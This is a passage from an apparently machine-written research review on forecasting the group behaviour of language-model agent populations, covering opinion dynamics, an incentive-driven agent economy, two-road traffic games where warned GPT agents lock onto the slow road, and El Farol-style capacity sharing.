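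Political communities tended to move to the right. The share with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 percent for Gemma, from 52 to 67 percent for Qwen and from 30 to 37 percent for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53 percent. These figures come from 1,920 communities but only 12 statements. Agreeing was the left-leaning answer for six statements and the right-leaning answer for the other six, so a simple preference for agreeing or disagreeing can't explain the shift. But 12 statements, chosen because agents were undecided about them, are too few to establish how the models lean on politics generally.

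### Fitting to groups instead of testing agents alone

This work relies only partly on probing a single agent, although Baumann and Starnini list it among studies that predict populations that way. The initial opinions come from agents that have received no messages, but El and colleagues fitted the leanings and pulls to opinion changes recorded in groups, using half of the questions and eight networks.

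This is a weaker kind of prediction than one made from isolated agents. The pulls differ too much between models to reuse one model's values for another, so someone must run a new model in communities before forecasting how its communities will behave, which a forecast is supposed to make unnecessary. The result on correct agents also shows that a fit to group data can't easily separate the effect of a contact's opinion from everything that accompanies it, such as the quality of the argument. A researcher who tests one agent alone can change a single contact's opinion and keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

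That stronger approach may still work when agents have different roles. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested single agents with 27 combinations of a claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's persona. Each factor mainly changed how many endorsements an agent needed before it accepted the claim, and adding up the three effects explained 92 percent of the variation. But their prompts gave agents only a count of endorsements, so free text is probably a bigger obstacle than personas.

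Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) also started from single agents in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. They measured how a language model changes its opinion after hearing from a source it trusts or distrusts, and the changes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a theoretical learning rule. They then simulated societies of 100 agents, but used simple mathematical learners instead of language models, so their group forecasts remain untested. They also object that one yes-or-no opinion per agent cannot represent agents that agree on some issues and disagree on others.

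### When every agent updates at once

In the main experiments of El and colleagues, all agents revised their opinions at the same moment. This can create oscillations that wouldn't occur if agents revised one at a time. Suppose two friendly agents hold opposite opinions and each follows the other. If one revises first, they agree and stay that way. If both revise at once, they swap opinions, then swap back in the next round. With a pull of 3 and no leaning either way, each copies the other with probability 0.95, so they swap in about 91 percent of such rounds.

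The model's energy, which El and colleagues call social pressure, explains the difference. Two friendly agents add 1 to the energy if they disagree and subtract 1 if they agree. When they disagree, either agent can lower the total by switching alone, but if both switch, they still disagree and the total is unchanged. According to *A fully parallel densely connected probabilistic Ising machine with inertia* (2026), Goles and co-workers proved that with symmetric ties and no randomness, simultaneous updating can end only in a fixed state or a two-step cycle. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) gives an example of four units in a ring, in alternating states, that cycle forever when updated together but settle when updated in turn. The ring stays evenly split during the cycle, so a forecaster who tracked only the average would miss the switching.

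The order of updates doesn't always matter. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) notes that processes that move in only one direction end in the same state whatever the order. Sharing a post is such a process if nobody can unshare it. Opinions, however, can move back. In most of the settings that El and colleagues studied, agents that switched sides more than twice were the second most common type, after agents that never switched, and some of that switching may come from the update schedule.

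El and colleagues also let GPT-4o-mini agents update at random times, on average once every two rounds. A version of the rule that allows for agents keeping their current answers predicted whole runs on new networks with 78.5 percent ordinary accuracy on political questions and 65.9 percent on mathematics. This was only slightly better than predicting no change at all, which gave 76.9 and 65.0 percent.

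### Agents that remember and choose their contacts

These communities are easier to forecast than most real ones because their networks are fixed and their agents' memories are empty. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, dropped both restrictions. They gave 50 agents personas and memories the agents wrote themselves, let them contact anyone on three simulated platforms, and ran the same world ten times. Of 37 statistics describing a world, 32 were stable across the runs. In every run, agents contacted many others early on and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Some of the same pairs formed across runs more often than chance or sociability would explain, but this result appeared only with the main combination of model and personas, so it may not be general.

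Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last. Alisch and colleagues gave one agent either the persona or the accumulated memory of another, and each change moved the agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the way towards the donor's. A response function measured from a persona alone would therefore become outdated as the agent gathers experience, even if statistics for the whole population remain predictable.

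### An economy that jumps

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, varied what agents stood to gain, which El and colleagues did not. Qian published the predictions and success criteria before running the experiment. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, for 18 rounds. The reward rose steadily from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents earned a separate bonus, γ, only at position 0, the target; this bonus represented control by an overseer. They also earned a small dividend for sharing a position with their neighbours. Qian tried three values of g (0.25, 0.7 and 2) with three of γ (2, 6 and 18), and ran each of the nine combinations eight times.

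The experiment was meant to test a law from Qian's earlier paper. Under this law, the population's average distance from the target is proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. A slightly larger bonus should then bring the population slightly closer. The law applies only if agents stay spread out, so Qian required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for agents scattered evenly over all positions. At least six of the nine combinations had to meet this and several other conditions. Otherwise, Qian would conclude that the experiment could not answer the question.

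None of the nine did. V never exceeded 4.85 in the 72 runs, and its median was zero, because nearly all the agents in a run gathered in one place. Grouping the settings by the ratio of the bonus to the peak reward shows where the agents gathered.

| Bonus ÷ peak reward | Runs that ended at or next to the target |
|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.25 | 0 of 24 |
| 0.67 to 0.75 | 3 of 24 |
| 2 to 6 | 24 of 24 |

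Qian describes this as a step at a ratio of 1, where the bonus equals the peak reward. But even with some additional runs, the experiment includes no ratio between 0.77 and 2, so the change could be sudden or gradual within that range. A jump at 1 could also occur without any interaction between agents. A single agent that wants the highest payment should choose position 12 when the ratio is below 1 and position 0 when it is above, and 20 such agents would do the same.

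The three exceptional runs are better evidence of a group effect, because those agents gathered at the target even though the reward was higher at the peak. All three runs had the same random seed, and each of the other seeds also led to nearly the same positions under different incentives. This suggests that something the seed fixes, such as the agents' starting positions, decided which of the two outcomes occurred. Qian instead attributes it to chance early in a run.

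Qian argues from the results that an intervention either switches such a population to another state or does nothing. In one follow-up comparison, raising γ from 6 to 6.5 had no useful effect, while lowering g from 0.7 to 0.2 moved all eight runs to the target. The comparison is uneven because γ changed by 8 percent and g by 71 percent, and Qian labels it exploratory.

Two earlier attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model had also failed to find the conditions the law requires. In one, the response to the reward was too weak to distinguish from noise, and in the other, the agents stayed scattered and ignored the incentives. Qian's conclusion that no tested population has a smooth regime is therefore based on two models and one family of games.

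### Identical information, unequal wealth

In a separate part of the study, Qian had agents bet against each other on which of eight states was true, with the winners splitting the pool. In five markets, two of the three agents were clones that saw the same clue. Qian predicted that the clones would finish within 10 percent of each other in at least four of the five. They finished equal in two markets, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 in a third, and with 0.375 and 0.625 in a fourth. The fifth had no valid result because nobody bet on the true state in one round.

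The clones had the same information but sampled their answers separately, and they bet very large amounts on one outcome. If their answers differed in a single round, one gained what the other lost. Later rounds didn't cancel the difference, because wealth carries over and neither clone had better information to win it back with. Qian writes that the losing clone was eliminated, but neither clone's final share was zero. Smaller bets would have kept the gap narrower. The clones are interchangeable before the market starts, so their wealth should still be equal on average over many markets.

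### Do the two studies conflict?

El and colleagues claim that an agent's chance of choosing an answer varies smoothly with its contacts' opinions, while Qian tested whether a population's average position varies smoothly with incentives. The first relationship can hold in a population where the second does not.

A group can change abruptly even when every agent in it responds smoothly. This happens under the biased majority-following formula that De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured in newer models. In a large group that has settled on one option, with a majority force of 2, support for the other option rises slowly from 2 to 15 percent as the bias towards it grows from 0 to 0.266. With a slightly larger bias, the mixed state disappears and support climbs to 99 percent. Banerjee and Moghaddas observed a similar pattern in simulated groups whose members had smooth response curves. Near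 a critical level of plausibility, the same claim under the same conditions sometimes spread to most of a group and sometimes to few.

The failed law, which Qian calls a mean-field model, assumes that agents stay dispersed and react in proportion to small changes. The experiment is evidence against only that kind of mean-field model. A mean-field forecast built from a measured response function can have several stable states and sudden jumps between them. The equation of El and colleagues, at its fitted temperature, is of this second kind.

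The two studies' tasks also favoured opposite results. El and colleagues selected questions on which agents wavered and asked for immediate answers, which makes gradual responses likely. Qian gave a much stronger model a table of payments with a clear best choice, which makes uniform behaviour likely. In *The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026), where agents decided whether to quarantine during a simulated epidemic, a new points system lowered the peak share of infected agents from about 0.5 to 0.3. About 60 to 70 percent of agents eventually quarantined under both systems, so incentives don't always produce an all-or-nothing response. The experiment compared only two systems, so it can't show whether behaviour changes smoothly between them.

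## Two roads and one shared traffic forecast

Unlike in most of the cases so far, an agent on a congested road loses by doing what the others do, because every extra driver slows down the rest. Traffic theory's standard forecast is that drivers spread out until nobody can gain by switching roads. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found that one sentence in a traffic report can put copies of one model far from that state, and that they can stay far from it for 100 rounds.

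### The equilibrium forecast

In 1952 the British transport analyst John Glen Wardrop proposed that drivers settle into a pattern in which all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. Traffic engineers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. In this model, no single driver can affect travel times.

Mean-field games extend the idea to agents that plan ahead. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, developed the theory in the 2000s. Each agent chooses its best response to the crowd, which consists of agents solving the same problem. A solution is a fixed point, meaning that if all agents expect a certain crowd and respond to it optimally, their choices produce that crowd. *Mean-Field-Type Games in Engineering* (2016) describes Wardrop's problem as a mean-field game with infinitely many commuters. For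 finite populations, *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (2021) explains that if everyone follows the mean-field solution, a single agent's incentive to deviate shrinks as the population grows.

Suppose each of two identical roads takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N commuters use it. An empty road takes 20 minutes and a road carrying everyone takes 100. The times are equal only at an even split, when both are 60 minutes. If 50 commuters split evenly, anyone who switched roads would be the 26th driver on the other road and take 61.6 minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

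Identical agents with identical information can't agree on who takes which road, so the best they can do is choose at random. If 50 agents each toss a fair coin, the split is slightly uneven on most days and the average trip takes 60.8 minutes.

The equilibrium forecast derives the agents' response from the assumption that they want short trips, whereas the forecasts in earlier sections started from a measured response. It also doesn't show how a crowd reaches the equilibrium. If every agent takes the road that was quicker yesterday, a 26:24 split becomes 0:50, then 50:0, then 0:50 again, although a 25:25 split would have lasted.

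### Four traffic reports

Ezaki and colleagues put 50 agents on these two roads for 60 rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Software assigned the first round's roads at random. After that, each agent saw a description of the travel times, the road it had taken and its travel time in each of the last five rounds, and the current round's traffic report, if there was one. The prompt also asked it to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate.

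The experiment compared four conditions, each tested with ten random seeds. One group got no report, another got both roads' travel times from the previous day, and a third got a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The last group got the same tip with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, which might congest that road.

| Report | Share choosing the previously emptier road | Agents changing road each round | Average trip |
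|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times | 0.69 | 66% | 71 min |
| Tip | 0.54 | 71% | 64 min |
| Tip and warning | 0.04 | 7% | 95 min |

Without a report, the agents switched roads together. In one run, they started with a random 21:29 split between the roads, which became 29:21 in the second round. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, making the split 2:48. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every day.

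With the warning, about 96 percent of agents used the same road day after day. At a 47:3 split, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would take 26.4 minutes as the fourth driver on the other road. Hardly any switched, even though their own records showed repeated slow trips. When the researchers continued the ten runs to round 100, the crowding persisted in all of them.

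A conventional traffic model would have predicted these agents poorly. Ezaki and colleagues ran one in which drivers estimate each road's travel time from experience and favour the quicker road, with some randomness. Publishing the previous day's travel times raised these drivers' average trip from 61 to 91 minutes, but made the GPT agents better off. The researchers set the model's parameters in advance rather than fitting them to the agents, so a tuned version might have done better.

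### Alternation and lock-in from one number

A model with one parameter reproduces both kinds of failure. The parameter, f, is the probability that an agent chooses the road that was emptier in the previous round. Road A's next share of the agents is f if it carried less than half of them in the previous round, and 1 − f if it carried more than half.

When f is above 0.5, most agents switch roads every day, because yesterday's emptier road becomes today's fuller one. With f = 0.96, 48 of the 50 agents are on one road today and 48 are on the other tomorrow. When f is below 0.5, the emptier road stays emptier. With f = 0.04, 48 agents use the same road every day, and the random start determines which road that is. The response curve has no fixed point in the first case, only a two-round cycle, and has two stable fixed points in the second, one for each road. The even split lasts only if f is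 exactly 0.5.

The cost of a round follows from the travel times. If a share p of agents is on road A, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)[20 + 80(1 − p)] = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

Since p is always either f or 1 − f, its distance from one half is the same as that of f. Averaging over rounds, and letting f now stand for the share actually observed in each round, gives

average trip = 60 + 160[(mean f − ½)² + Var f]

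The average travel time is also 93.9 minutes when f stays constant at 0.96 or 0.04. An operator who saw only that average couldn't tell alternation from lock-in, although the remedies might differ.

The variance term matters more for the other two reports. With the tip, the average f was almost balanced and added only 0.4 minutes, but variation from round to round added about 4. The variance of f was about 0.026, five times what 50 independent agents with a constant f would produce, so the group varied as much as about nine independent agents would. With yesterday's travel times, the average response added about 6 minutes and variation added about 5.

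The cost formula is exact for any population, including people, because it follows from the travel times alone. It gives the cost once f is known, but a forecaster has to know f in advance, and f is not always constant.

An experiment by Ezaki and colleagues shows this. Halfway through five locked-in runs, at round 31, they replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times. In that round, 96 to 100 percent of agents chose the road that had been emptier the day before, which moved the crowd to the other side. The next day's report was just as lopsided, but the agents divided much more evenly, and the average trip fell to between 60 and 71 minutes. Their personal histories differed between the two days. Before the first, they had had a run of slow trips on one road, and before the second, they had just switched roads and been slow again. A response curve that depends only on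 the last split would miss the effect of that history.

Personal history also explains why 99 percent of agents changed roads each round in the runs without a report. If each agent had chosen the emptier road with probability 0.96, independently of its own past, only about 92 percent would have changed. The few agents that were out of step with the crowd also switched every round, so they stayed out of step, and in one run about four of the 50 agents had a nearly empty road throughout.

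### A warning that makes itself false

The warning is a self-defeating forecast, one that people or agents make false by acting on it. It predicts that drivers will move to the emptier road. Agents that expect this stay away, so the road remains empty. Social scientists have discussed such forecasts since at least the 1930s, when the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about them. Unusually, the agents here repeated the mistake for up to 100 rounds despite daily evidence against it.

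Avoiding a road that others are about to crowd is sensible for one driver but fails when all the drivers reason alike, so a test of one agent would probably not reveal the problem. In a sample of 2,750 reasons the warned agents gave, 89 percent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations fit the behaviour, though they don't prove how the model reached its choice.

Treating these agents as identical is accurate. In groups of 20, 98 of 100 warned agents chose the emptier road in fewer than 10 percent of rounds, and the differences between agents were no larger than chance would produce among identical ones. But identical agents need not reach the equilibrium. A forecaster who measured f under the warning and iterated it would predict the lock-in, while one who assumed that agents respond optimally would predict 60 minutes. However, Ezaki and colleagues calculated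 f from whole groups, so making this forecast from isolated agents remains untested.

Copies also struggle in other experiments when they need to make different choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested small groups of copies in about 53,000 games. They did well in games that reward matching, but tended to choose the same action even when the best joint result required different ones. Knowing that the other players were copies didn't help, because it gave them no way to decide who should take which action.

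An inability to choose at random does not fully explain this. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), paired models tried to give different answers from each other. Two copies of the same model still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random pair of models. When the researchers instead had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies matched only 4 percent of the time. The models could vary their answers but apparently did so less when thinking about what the other player would do. The traffic prompt also asked agents to think about the other drivers, which may have made their choices more alike.

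### Forecasting a mixture of reports

Ezaki and colleagues made one real forecast from measured responses. They gave the tip and warning to some agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. In groups where everyone got the same report, f had averaged 0.038 with the warning and 0.695 with the times. If both kinds of agent kept these responses when mixed, a population with a fraction w of warned agents would have

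f = 0.038w + 0.695(1 − w)

This equals 0.5 when 30 percent of agents get the warning, so warning a minority should bring the roads close to balance.

The table compares the forecast with groups of 20 agents. Imbalance is the average distance of a road's share from one half, so it is 0 at an even split and 0.5 when all the agents are on one road. The third column adds the chance variation that 20 independent agents would produce.

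| Agents warned | Forecast imbalance | Forecast with independent draws | Observed imbalance | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 71 min |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 65 min |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 69 min |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 80 min |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 95 min |

The forecast gets the overall shape right, including the surprising result that warning a few agents shortens the average trip. But it underestimates the imbalance where accuracy matters most. With five agents warned, it predicts 0.03, and the observed figure was 0.14.

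Chance accounts for only part of that gap. In groups of 50 with 12 agents warned, independent draws would give an imbalance of 0.06, down from 0.09 in the smaller groups. The observed imbalance barely changed, at 0.13. The excess over chance therefore seems unlikely to disappear in larger populations, although the comparison uses only three runs of one size and five of the other.

The average responses also changed when the groups mixed. With 25 of 50 agents warned, the predicted imbalance was 0.13 and the observed imbalance was 0.20, a gap too large to be chance. If the warned agents behaved as before, the unwarned agents must have chosen the emptier road about 56 percent of the time instead of 70. A mixed population produces travel times and personal histories that neither group produces alone, so responses measured in separate groups may not hold in a mixed one.

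Sending different messages to identical agents is still a promising way to spread them out. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) simulated a road network in which selfish choices slow everyone down. A central system could steer even large numbers of agents to the best collective outcome by choosing which signals they saw. The agents were simple learning programs rather than language models, and the system had to know how they learned.

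### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison of tip and warning with five seeds for each of several other models and settings. Under the warning, agents shifted away from the emptier road in nearly every case, but they did not always lock in completely.

| Model | f with tip | Trip with tip | f with warning | Trip with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 0.56 | 65.2 min | 0.04 | 94.0 min |
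| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0.69 | 66.9 min | 0.26 | 70.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 62.3 min | 0.21 | 74.7 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 85.3 min | 0.13 | 88.0 min |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.24 | 78.1 min | 0.13 | 83.3 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 0.36 | 67.8 min | 0.19 | 78.4 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 0.05 | 92.4 min | 0.07 | 89.5 min |

The good result with the tip alone now looks like luck. It occurred because GPT-5.4 mini happened to follow the tip about half the time. Claude and Gemini agents mostly avoided the recommended road even without a warning, so adding one could do less harm. For both, the warning made the average response more lopsided but steadier, and the effects of these two changes on the overall result partly cancelled out.

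In three of the five Claude runs with the warning, just under 21 percent of agents changed roads per round. The researchers call a population frozen if at most 20 percent do, so these runs narrowly missed the definition. Knowing a model's f is therefore more useful than knowing whether it "freezes."

Reasoning reduced the damage in GPT-5.4 mini but not in the newer GPT-6 Luna. At its default setting, Luna locked onto one road in all ten runs, with or without the warning. When it was given only the tip, 88 percent of its reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, so it seems to have come up with the warning on its own. A more capable model that thinks longer therefore won't necessarily come closer to equilibrium, because its copies may all take the same reasoning one step further.

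Small changes to the report can also affect the outcome. One rewording of the warning left the lock-in intact, but another, which said only that the road "may not stay clear", reduced the average trip to 83 minutes. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding them to the tip raised it from 64 to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip. More information can therefore shorten or lengthen trips, depending on whether the response is above or below 0.5.

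### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20, for 40 rounds. Half the groups got yesterday's travel times and half got the tip and warning. Their trips averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes, respectively, about what they would get by choosing roads with coin tosses. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

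People chose the emptier road 51 percent of the time under both reports, but individuals differed widely and consistently. Some nearly always followed the report, and others nearly always did the opposite. How often a person chose the emptier road in the first half of the game correlated with how often they chose it in the second half, at 0.73 under the travel-time report and 0.81 under the warning. For the agents, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.23. Among the people who got the warning, 38 said they took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they usually took the other road because they expected drivers to switch. So people also second-guessed each other, but not all in the same direction.

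That diversity probably kept the human groups balanced, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The comparison with agents is also imperfect because the people earned a bonus for short trips and, unlike the agents, weren't asked to anticipate how others would react.

In a second experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents in 24 groups of 20, all of which got the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The agents weren't told about the people.

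| Agents among 20 players | People choosing the emptier road | Average trip, whole group | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 83% | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 91% | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

The agents almost never took the emptier road, while people increasingly did. As a result, a forecast that combined the responses of all-human and all-agent groups overestimated the imbalance in all three mixtures. It predicted 0.11, 0.23 and 0.35, but the observed values were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.26. When 15 agents all choose one road, the imbalance can't fall below 0.25, so the five people in the third mixture had removed nearly all the imbalance they could.

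The agents had longer trips than the people. If all 15 agents take one road, that road takes 80 minutes and the other takes 40, and the observed averages were close to both figures. Over the whole experiment, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. If these agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have done worse than the people who chose for themselves, although the mixed groups as a whole did better than groups made up only of agents.

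People didn't need to understand the situation to benefit from it. On average, they estimated the share of AI players at 63, 67 and 69 percent when the true share was 25, 50 and 75 percent. They may have kept choosing the road that had been quick, which the agents did not do. In groups of 20 agents that got the warning, an agent that reached the quick road nearly always went back to the slow one the next day.

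In all eight sets of three groups, imbalance rose with the number of agents. The reported p-value of 0.004 assumes the sets were independent, although some of them drew on people recruited at the same time. The size of the difference between groups of five agents and groups of 15 is more persuasive than the test.

### Simulations that came closer to equilibrium

Some LLM drivers do find the equilibrium. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025), 40 agents chose daily between a road that takes 20 minutes plus 3 for each driver on it and one that takes 40 minutes plus 1 for each driver on it. On the first day, all 40 took the road that is quicker when empty, and the trip took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 agents were on that road and 25 on the other. Both roads then took 65 minutes, and the agents stayed where they were.

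The agents' design helps explain the difference. Liu and colleagues instructed theirs to be reluctant to change their habits, which makes a crowd move gradually. If 96 percent of drivers start on one of the two identical roads, and one in ten drivers on the slower road switches each day, the crowded road's share falls to 86, 78 and then 70 percent over the first three days. After a week the roads are nearly balanced, and from then on the busier road carries about 53 percent of drivers.

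Liu and colleagues tested the effect of that reluctance by removing it in a related simulation, in which agents chose when to leave home instead of which road to take. The agents then overreacted to delays and settled slowly or not at all. When agents were not told to remember that others were adjusting too, they left earlier and earlier to beat the traffic. Thinking about other drivers therefore helped in this simulation, but under the traffic warning it appears to have kept agents on the slow road. Liu and colleagues call these tests brief, and the route-choice result comes from a single 20-day simulation.

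The average number of drivers on each road is a misleading test of equilibrium. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, ran 18 GPT-4o agents for 40 rounds on two identical roads, where the equilibrium is nine agents on each. They described past rounds to the agents in eight formats. In most formats, each road averaged close to nine agents, but a crowd that alternates between roads has the same average. The share of agents on the emptier road in each round shows how evenly they split. It was about 40 percent when agents got a summary of past rounds and about 15 percent when they got the full transcript, including their own earlier reasoning.

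The same agents came much closer to the equilibrium forecast when the equilibrium required them all to do the same thing. Goodyear and colleagues added a shortcut linking the two roads, which created a third route. Taking it is never worse for a single driver, but if everyone does, they are all worse off than before. This is known as Braess's paradox. When the agents got a summary of their own past choices and how much better they could have done, an average of 17.7 out of 18 took the shortcut, compared with an average of 14.8 out of 18 people in an earlier laboratory experiment. Agents that act alike are therefore closer to the equilibrium forecast than people are in one game and further from it in another.

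*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) takes the assumption of identical agents to its limit by using a single LLM to represent all the drivers making the same journey. When the LLM itself set the proportion of drivers taking each route, traffic kept swinging for all 50 simulated days in five of six tests. Sun and Li then let the LLM choose only which routes should gain drivers, while a fixed rule set the size of each change and made it smaller every day. With this rule, traffic approached equilibrium within about ten days on all three road networks tested.

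Most of that stability comes from the rule, since a simple program that always favoured yesterday's quickest route did about as well with the same shrinking steps. The method also assumes that drivers choose independently once the proportions are set, so it can't be used to tell whether separate copies would make correlated choices. Agents that belong to different people don't shrink their steps this way unless their builders include such a rule.

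## Many agents competing for limited capacity

Many resources, such as charging stations, servers and wireless channels, work normally up to a hard limit and then fail or turn requests away, unlike a road, which slows gradually as drivers join. Copies of one agent can share a resource with a hard limit very well if each independently decides at random whether to use it, with the right probability. Language-model agents have mostly done much worse. Two studies link this problem to greater intelligence, but their comparisons are weak.

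### A forecast that defeats itself

The standard model of this problem comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Every Thursday, a hundred people each decide, without consulting one another, whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. They enjoy the evening only if no more than 60 turn up. When they decide, they know only the attendance in past weeks.

Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Arthur therefore gave each person a different set of rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and had them use whichever rule had worked best recently. Suppose 70 percent of the rules in use predict more than 60 people. Only about 30 people then turn up, so those rules prove wrong and people switch to others. Attendance in such simulations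 keeps fluctuating but averages about 60.

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into a simpler game in 1997. In their minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options, and those on the less popular option win. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of the last m winning options. Each agent receives a few strategies at random and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

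Hart, Jefferies and colleagues (2000), in *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, explain how much the number of agents on one option fluctuates. Agents that use the same strategy form a crowd, because they always make the same choice. Agents that use the exact opposite strategy form an anticrowd, whose choices cancel those of the crowd. The variance is

σ² = ¼ Σ (crowd − anticrowd)²

where the sum covers every pair of opposite strategies. If N agents all follow unrelated strategies, each adds ¼, so the variance is N/4, the same as for N coin tosses. If all N follow one strategy, there is no anticrowd and the variance is N²/4. For 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is about 16 in the first case and 500 in the second.

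Most games fall between these extremes. When 101 agents have two strategies each and remember only two rounds, the theory predicts that about 24 will use the most popular strategy and two will use its opposite. The standard deviation is 10 to 14, compared with 5 if the agents tossed coins. A longer memory allows more strategies. With a memory of five or six rounds, crowds and anticrowds become similar in size, and the agents do better than they would by tossing coins. Adaptive agents can therefore beat chance only if they are varied enough for opposite responses to coexist.

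### A thousand agents and 700 places

Suppose 1,000 agents share a system that can serve 700 at a time. If each requests access independently with probability 0.67, demand averages 670, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.67 × 0.33), or 14.9. Capacity is about two standard deviations above average demand, so demand exceeds it in only about 2 percent of rounds. The agents are identical, yet they use nearly all of the capacity and rarely overload it.

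A pairwise correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation of demand from 14.9 to 49.3, by the variance formula for correlated agents. The same 30 places then provide a margin of only 0.6 standard deviations, and if demand is roughly normally distributed, it exceeds capacity in about 27 percent of rounds. To restore a margin of two standard deviations, an operator would have to lower the access probability to about 0.60, which leaves about 100 places empty on average.

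Self-interested agents would not choose to go with probability 0.67 on their own. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) defines the payoffs as a gain for going when there is room, a loss for going when the bar is overcrowded, and zero for staying at home. If everyone else goes with probability 0.67, there is room about 98 percent of the time, so each agent does best to go every week. When the gain and the loss are equal, agents are indifferent between going and staying at home only if the bar is overcrowded half of the time. The loss would have to be nearly 50 times the gain for them to settle at 0.67. Randomised access therefore works only if someone sets the probability and the agents stick to it.

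### Three or four agents

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave groups of three or four language-model agents a choice like this for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents received the group size, the capacity, and attendance figures for the last five to ten rounds. Many of the prompts also described a personality, such as "optimist" or "contrarian".

With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, while smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8 percent. Agents that requested at random, with probability equal to capacity divided by group size, would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent. With three agents and a capacity of one, random requests would have overloaded it in 25.9 percent. Among groups whose agents shared a personality, the overload rate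 ranged from 25 percent for risk-averse agents to 89 percent for optimists.

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make collective failure more likely, but they acknowledge that the comparison was uncontrolled. Group size, capacity, model, personality and the method of adding randomness all varied at once across their 43 runs. They also give no confidence intervals for the two main rates.

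The random baseline is a harsh standard because the agents weren't rewarded for preventing overloads. Each agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or holding back during an overload, and lost a point otherwise. In a group of four with a capacity of two, requesting earns a point if at most one of the other three requests, and holding back earns one only if all three do. These outcomes are equally likely when everyone requests with probability 0.65, which overloads the system 57 percent of the time. The smaller models were therefore close to the theoretical prediction for independent, self-interested players, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

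The figure for larger models is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so a rate of 72.5 percent means that the average agent takes part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models belonged to a cluster of 42 whose members took part in overloads in only 20.6 percent of rounds on average. Even if the cluster's other 23 members never took part in one, these 19 could average no more than 46 percent. Unless the 72.5 percent comes from other runs, one of the figures must be wrong.

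The optimists overloaded the capacity because each of them requested too often. Their choices were almost uncorrelated, and three agents that each request independently 79 percent of the time would also overload a capacity of one in 89 percent of rounds. A mean-field forecast could have predicted this from their response function. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronised the agents, but their measurements point to a simpler cause, at least in the groups with a shared personality.

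### Seven small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran seven agents on six small models of 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2. Each model received only a string of recent demand figures and predicted the next digit. Software summed the probabilities of all digits up to the capacity, C, to get the model's estimate of the chance that there would be room. An adjustable number then set how far each agent followed that estimate or acted against it.

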